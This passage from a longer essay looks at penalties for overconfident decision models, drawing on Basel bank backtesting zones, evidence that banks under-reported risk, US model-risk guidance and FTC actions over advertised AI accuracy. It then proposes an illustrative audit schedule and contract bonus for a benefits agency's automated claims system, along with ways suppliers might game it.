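| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% | 0.03% |

Older documents call the amber zone yellow. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier and may ban the model. A single trading desk loses the use of its model after more than 12 exceptions in a year. It must then use the regulators' standard formula, which doesn't give the bank the discretion that its own model does. Any day for which the bank can't produce a figure also counts as an exception, so the bank can't avoid exceptions by losing data.

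A sound model leaves the green zone by bad luck in 10.8% of years. Over ten separate years, the chance of at least one unlucky year is 68%, but most unlucky years bring only five or six exceptions. Averaged over all possible results, bad luck raises a sound bank's requirement by about 1.7%.

Bad models often stay in the green zone. A model that produces exceptions on 2% of days, twice as many as it should, stays there in 44% of years, and one that produces them on 3% of days stays there in 13% of years. The Basel Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off would clear nearly all sound models and also catch all the bad ones.

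The Committee chose the multipliers to roughly correct the understatement. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank is reporting a loss it exceeds on 2% of days instead of 1%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.13 times as large, so the multiplier rises by the same factor, from 1.50 to 1.70.

This makes the penalty more of a correction than a punishment. Take a bank with exceptions on 3% of days. On the same normal assumption, it understates its risk by 19%, which cuts its capital requirement by 19% if it shrinks every estimate equally. The multiplier then adds 21% on average, so the bank holds 0.81 × 1.21, or 98%, of the proper requirement. An honest bank holds nearly 102%, because chance exceptions raise its multiplier in some years. The dishonest bank needs slightly less capital and gets the saving before the penalty, so banks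 would gain from understating risk if supervisors never banned a model.

### What the banks did

Early evidence showed that banks were too cautious. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) looked at 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian commercial banks. They expected 74 exceptions and found two. The banks had overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. Fear of the penalty may partly explain this, but the researchers also attribute it to how banks combined the risks of their separate businesses, which allowed too little for gains in one to offset losses in another.

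The models also looked more cautious than they were, because many banks used an easier test. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most US and international banks checked their models against profits that included fees, commissions and trading during the day, none of which the models covered. If a bank with a VaR of 10 million loses 11 million on its positions but earns 2 million in fees, it records a loss of 9 million and no exception. Under the current rules, banks must exclude fees and commissions. They must also count exceptions a second way, using the results they would have had if their positions had not changed since the previous evening, and use the higher count.

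*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large US banks before and during the financial crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' average VaR was roughly twice the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis, every bank had far too many exceptions, often in clusters. Yet over the whole period, four of the five had an exception rate that was not significantly different from 1%, so a regulator who looked only at the long-run average would have judged those four well calibrated.

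The models adapted slowly because they drew on an average of about three years of market history, but this may not be the whole explanation. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) followed 16 commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. A sound model should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, but the banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009.

Exceptions rose most at banks short of capital. When a bank's equity (its owners' stake) fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. This is suspicious because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that figure on 1% of days. Banks that had just crossed out of the green zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank inside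 the zone has a lot to lose by leaving it, while one that has left has already incurred much of the penalty.

Bad models could also explain why banks with five exceptions go on to have more, but Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to change abruptly between four exceptions and five. They also found that banks' reported risk responded less to recent market swings when equity was low. This is decent evidence of strategic reporting, though it rests on 16 banks and many of the exceptions come from a single crisis. In *Risk Modelling*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova identify one way distressed banks could report lower risk, which was to use a longer history than the rules required. The calmer years presumably diluted the recent turmoil.

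Banks overstated their risk when capital was easy to find and understated it when capital was scarce, which is when accurate figures mattered most. An agency faces a similar problem when it is short of reviewers. Its managers will be most tempted to accept high confidence scores in a busy January, because the penalty may not come until summer.

### Effective challenge

US bank regulators also want someone inside the bank to catch overconfidence before it does damage. They call this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. At the benefits agency, this expert could be a statistician who understands calibration tables, doesn't report to the manager whose budget depends on the savings, and can get the threshold raised. A committee that can only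 note its concerns would not have enough standing.

Effective challenge was part of 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge but is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to KPMG, regulators can still criticise a bank when poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

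The revision also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads a borrower's payslips. The exclusion makes some sense, since guidance written for statistical models might fit language models badly, but it leaves banks to devise their own controls for the systems they have the least experience with. The regulators plan to ask for information on such systems.

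### Penalties for accuracy claims

Consumer law covers a different kind of overconfidence, overstated accuracy in a supplier's marketing. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, independent testing on general-purpose text found it was 53% accurate. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. Workado paid nothing, according to the law firm Benesch, but each later violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

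Evolv sells AI weapons scanners, mostly to schools and venues. The FTC alleged that it falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing at a school. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, so staff had far more bags to check. The labour saving and the detection rate therefore depended on different settings. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It told the BBC that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology and that the settlement involved no money.

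In Texas, the attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, whose software writes summaries of patients' records for hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. The attorney general considered the figures likely inaccurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The 2024 settlement included no financial penalty but required the company to disclose more clearly how it describes the software's performance and how the software could cause harm.

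A buyer could have questioned that figure without an investigation. Showing with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. At 12 minutes each, that would take 60,000 hours. A supplier that advertises such a rate should be able to explain who did the checking.

None of the three companies paid any money over its accuracy claims. By contrast, the FTC (2026) collected $930,000 from Cox Media Group and two other firms over an "Active Listening" service that supposedly targeted adverts using people's conversations. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists. Without a settlement, getting the money could have been slow, because the FTC would have had to win a final order in its own proceedings and then bring a second case in federal court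 (DLA Piper, 2026).

The FTC has become more lenient towards AI tools in general but not towards false claims about them. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that users could have misused to create fake reviews. In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy under which a wrong output is not deceptive in itself, but misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are can be. This would come close to banning advertised overconfidence. However, it would do little for benefits claimants, because they never bought anything, and a supplier could avoid the policy by not advertising an accuracy figure.

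### Fines, liability, contracts and extra reviews

A large fine gets a company's attention, as the one against Uber did. But regulators generally have to prove that an organisation broke the law, and poor calibration alone usually isn't illegal. Fining a public agency is also awkward, because the money may come out of the budget that pays its reviewers.

Liability compensates the person harmed, but it is a weak incentive when few people sue. If a wrongly refused claimant can recover 1,000 euros but only 5% of such claimants go to court, a wrong refusal costs the agency 50 euros on average. A review also costs 50 euros, so reviewing a refusal would only break even if the refusal were certain to be wrong. To restore the incentive, damages would have to be 20 times as high, or a court would have to let claimants sue as a group. Even then, the money can arrive years late, as it did for many victims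 of Robodebt.

A contract can work faster and can directly reward a supplier for reporting its system's confidence honestly. Suppose an agency adds up the Brier loss, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, over a month's 10,000 claims. Its present system scores 312 points, while paying every claim with 96% confidence would score 384. If the supplier earns 1,000 euros for each point by which its system beats that baseline, its bonus is 72,000 euros a month.

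Reporting 96% confidence on the 200 hardest claims would raise the loss by 34 points and cost the supplier 34,000 euros, nearly half of its bonus. If the supplier instead corrected its overconfidence on the 600 hardest claims, it would gain about 12,000 euros a month without improving any answers. The weakness is that the agency has to want such a contract, and an agency that profits from overconfidence has no reason to ask for one.

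Mandatory review avoids that problem if an outside body imposes it. When a system fails a calibration test, people must review some or all of the cases it used to decide alone. The organisation loses the savings that made overconfidence attractive, and the money goes towards finding errors. Mandatory review seems the best penalty for a public agency, with the contract bonus as a second incentive for the supplier.

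### An illustrative schedule

The Basel table carries over to the benefits agency surprisingly well. A payment that the system makes with 99% confidence should be wrong at most 1% of the time, just as a bank should exceed its VaR on 1% of days. So an outside auditor could re-examine 250 of these payments each quarter, at a cost of 12,500 euros, and use the same zones. The following schedule is only an illustration, and no regulator uses it:

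| Errors in 250 payments | Zone | What the agency must do next quarter | Extra reviews a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 5–6 | Amber | Review a random 5% of confident payments | 395 | €19,750 |
| 7–9 | Amber | Review a random 10% of them | 790 | €39,500 |
| 10 or more | Red | Stop automatic payments on new claims until the system passes a fresh test | Up to 7,900 | Up to €395,000 |

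As before, existing claimants would keep receiving their money in the red zone. The agency's current system gets only about 0.25% of these payments wrong, so it would reach the amber zone by chance about once in 2,000 quarters.

Refusals need a separate test. The system makes about 300 confident refusals a quarter, and 20% of them are wrong. A sample of 250 would contain about 50 errors, which is far into the red zone. Officers would then have to review all the confident refusals, which would be worth doing whatever the test showed.

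The random reviews in the amber zone cost more than they save. If 2% of payments were wrong, reviewing 395 of them would cost 19,750 euros and catch about eight errors, worth 8,000 euros. But the reviews also provide 395 more results each month, which would soon show whether the bad quarter was just bad luck.

### How the schedule could fail

The test covers only payments reported at 99% confidence, so a supplier could game it by reporting 96% on the hardest claims. The auditor therefore has to test every confidence level above the threshold. If the supplier had done this, a sample of 50 claims at 96% would contain about 25 errors instead of the expected two.

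A cleverer supplier could hide its system's overconfidence on hard claims by mixing them with easy ones. If the system reported 98% confidence on both the 8,000 easy claims and the 200 hardest, it would be right on 98.3% of them, so it would pass a calibration test of the whole group, and no officer would see the 200 hard claims. The Brier bonus would still fall from 72,000 euros to about 32,000, which is a strong reason to use both penalties.

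Like the banks that counted their fees, the agency could also lower its measured error rate by starting to count thousands of easy cases, such as routine renewals, as automated decisions. The auditor should define in advance what counts as a decision, and draw the sample only after the decisions are final.

**Excessive caution.** An agency that fears the amber zone might defer claims that don't need human review. Reviewing another 1,000 payments the system is confident about would cost 50,000 euros and catch two or three errors. The schedule doesn't discourage this because it penalises only overconfidence. The contract bonus also helps here, since a supplier that cautiously reported 90% on the 8,000 easy claims would lose its entire bonus.

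With small samples, luck affects both the audit result and the contract bonus. If 2% of the payments were wrong, twice what the system claims, the agency would still get a green result in 44% of quarters. The auditor can also combine the last four quarters. By the Basel Committee's method, the amber zone for 1,000 payments begins at 15 errors and the red zone at 24, and the same system would stay green only about 10% of the time. If the agency estimated the bonus from 1,000 automated claims a year, luck would typically move the monthly average by about 17,000 euros in either direction, so a supplier would reasonably ask for a cap on its losses.

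An auditor can investigate a rent claim within days, but a lender may wait three years to find out whether a borrower repays. By then the manager who approved the system may have left. The lender could hold back part of the supplier's fee until the results are in, and meanwhile judge the system by early signs, such as payments missed in the first six months. This schedule would be a poor choice for a bail score, because some outcomes never become visible.

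Suppose the auditor finds two clear errors and six claims on which careful officers disagree. If the disputed claims count as errors, the total is eight and the agency receives the higher amber penalty. Leaving them out would reduce the total to two, a green result, and the agency would soon learn to dispute everything. A fair compromise is to count each disputed claim as half an error, for a total of five, because such claims never deserved 99% confidence. A missing file should count as a full error, as a missing figure does for a bank.

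The probabilities in the Basel table assume that exceptions are independent, which they clearly weren't in 2008. A broken data feed could likewise cause eight wrong payments in one afternoon. Banks have to document and explain every exception, and the agency should do the same, because a broken feed needs a different repair from an overconfident model. The explanation shouldn't cancel the penalty, however, because the agency would then have a reason to attribute every error to a special cause.
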